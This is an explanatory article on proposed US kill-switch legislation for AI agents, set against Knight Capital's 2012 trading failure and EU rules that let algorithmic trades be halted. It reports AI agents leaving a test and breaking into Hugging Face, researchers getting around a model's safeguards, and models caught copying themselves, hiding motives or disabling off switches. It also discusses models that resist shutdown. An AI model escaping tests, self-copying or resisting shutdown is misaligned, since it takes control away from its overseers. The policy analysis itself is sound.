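According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), the sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in in support of the bill. The bill might not have covered the break-in, though, because it excludes events during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that a test is no longer structured once the agents have left it. The bill probably would not have covered the June suspension either, since researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards but Anthropic knew of no resulting harm.

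Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the milder Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would publish standards for organisations that use agents. Common Dreams notes that the standards would be voluntary. The sponsors want businesses and federal agencies to be able to find and stop unauthorised agents in their own networks, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Congress had passed no law on stopping AI systems by early October. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

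### The example of trading firms

Financial regulators faced a similar problem with ordinary software. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital updated the program that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of eight servers. Old code on that server began to buy and sell shares without limit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight had made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million.

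Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, because the old code then started running on those servers too.

Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, at every trading venue they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Trading venues must also be able to cancel a member's orders, so that stopping them does not depend entirely on a firm that has lost control.

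The rule defines the stop by its result: no orders are left in the market. A comparable rule for AI agents would require a deployer to be able to cancel every payment, message or booking that has not yet taken effect. The Kill Switch Act has no such requirement. Knight's completed trades left it holding billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to buy. Cancelling its remaining orders would not have undone those trades, but it could have limited how many there were.

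### Objections to a switch, and the replies

Businesses worry about disruption because an order against one model stops the work of every customer using it, however harmless that work is. The Kill Switch Act would partly address this by requiring the Secretary to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version, and to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. A narrower step might have been enough in June. The dispute ended with a filter that sends more cybersecurity requests to an older model, and Anthropic could perhaps have sent all cybersecurity requests there on the first evening.

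A government with weak reasons or an impostor sending a false command can also misuse an off switch. Perez would require proof of who issued a stop command. He would also require emergency orders to state their reasons, expire unless the authority renews them, and set the conditions for restarting. Supporters of the bill can answer that it names its triggers and allows an appeal, which is more than the export controls did in June. But the bill would leave those controls in place, so a government that found the bill's conditions inconvenient could still use the controls instead.

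The opposite danger is that nobody uses a shutdown power when it is needed. Perez describes a man whose clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them was allowed to use. He died ten days later. The Kill Switch Act has a similar gap because it allows the Secretary to order a shutdown but never requires it.

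The technical objection is that there is no single thing to switch off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems run across many computers. Semafor adds that models may copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that people have already caught models trying all three. Perez lists six places to halt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and different companies usually control them. No law he examined covers the servers, the chips or the electricity. An order to a developer also would not stop a copy that someone else has downloaded, which is why such a copy makes a good fallback for a deployer.

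One supporter, quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, replies that no law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down. Another compares the bill to a car's brakes and argues that companies that can stop their agents will release them faster and sell them for more demanding work. The first reply is stronger. A switch that works only on models the developer hosts is still worth having, because many organisations use hosted models, and in June one took effect for all of Anthropic's customers at once.

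The argument is less convincing for a model that resists shutdown. The bill treats sabotage of a shutdown as grounds for an emergency order, but that order would go to the company whose off switch had just failed. To comply, the company would need controls that the model can't reach, which the bill does not specifically require.
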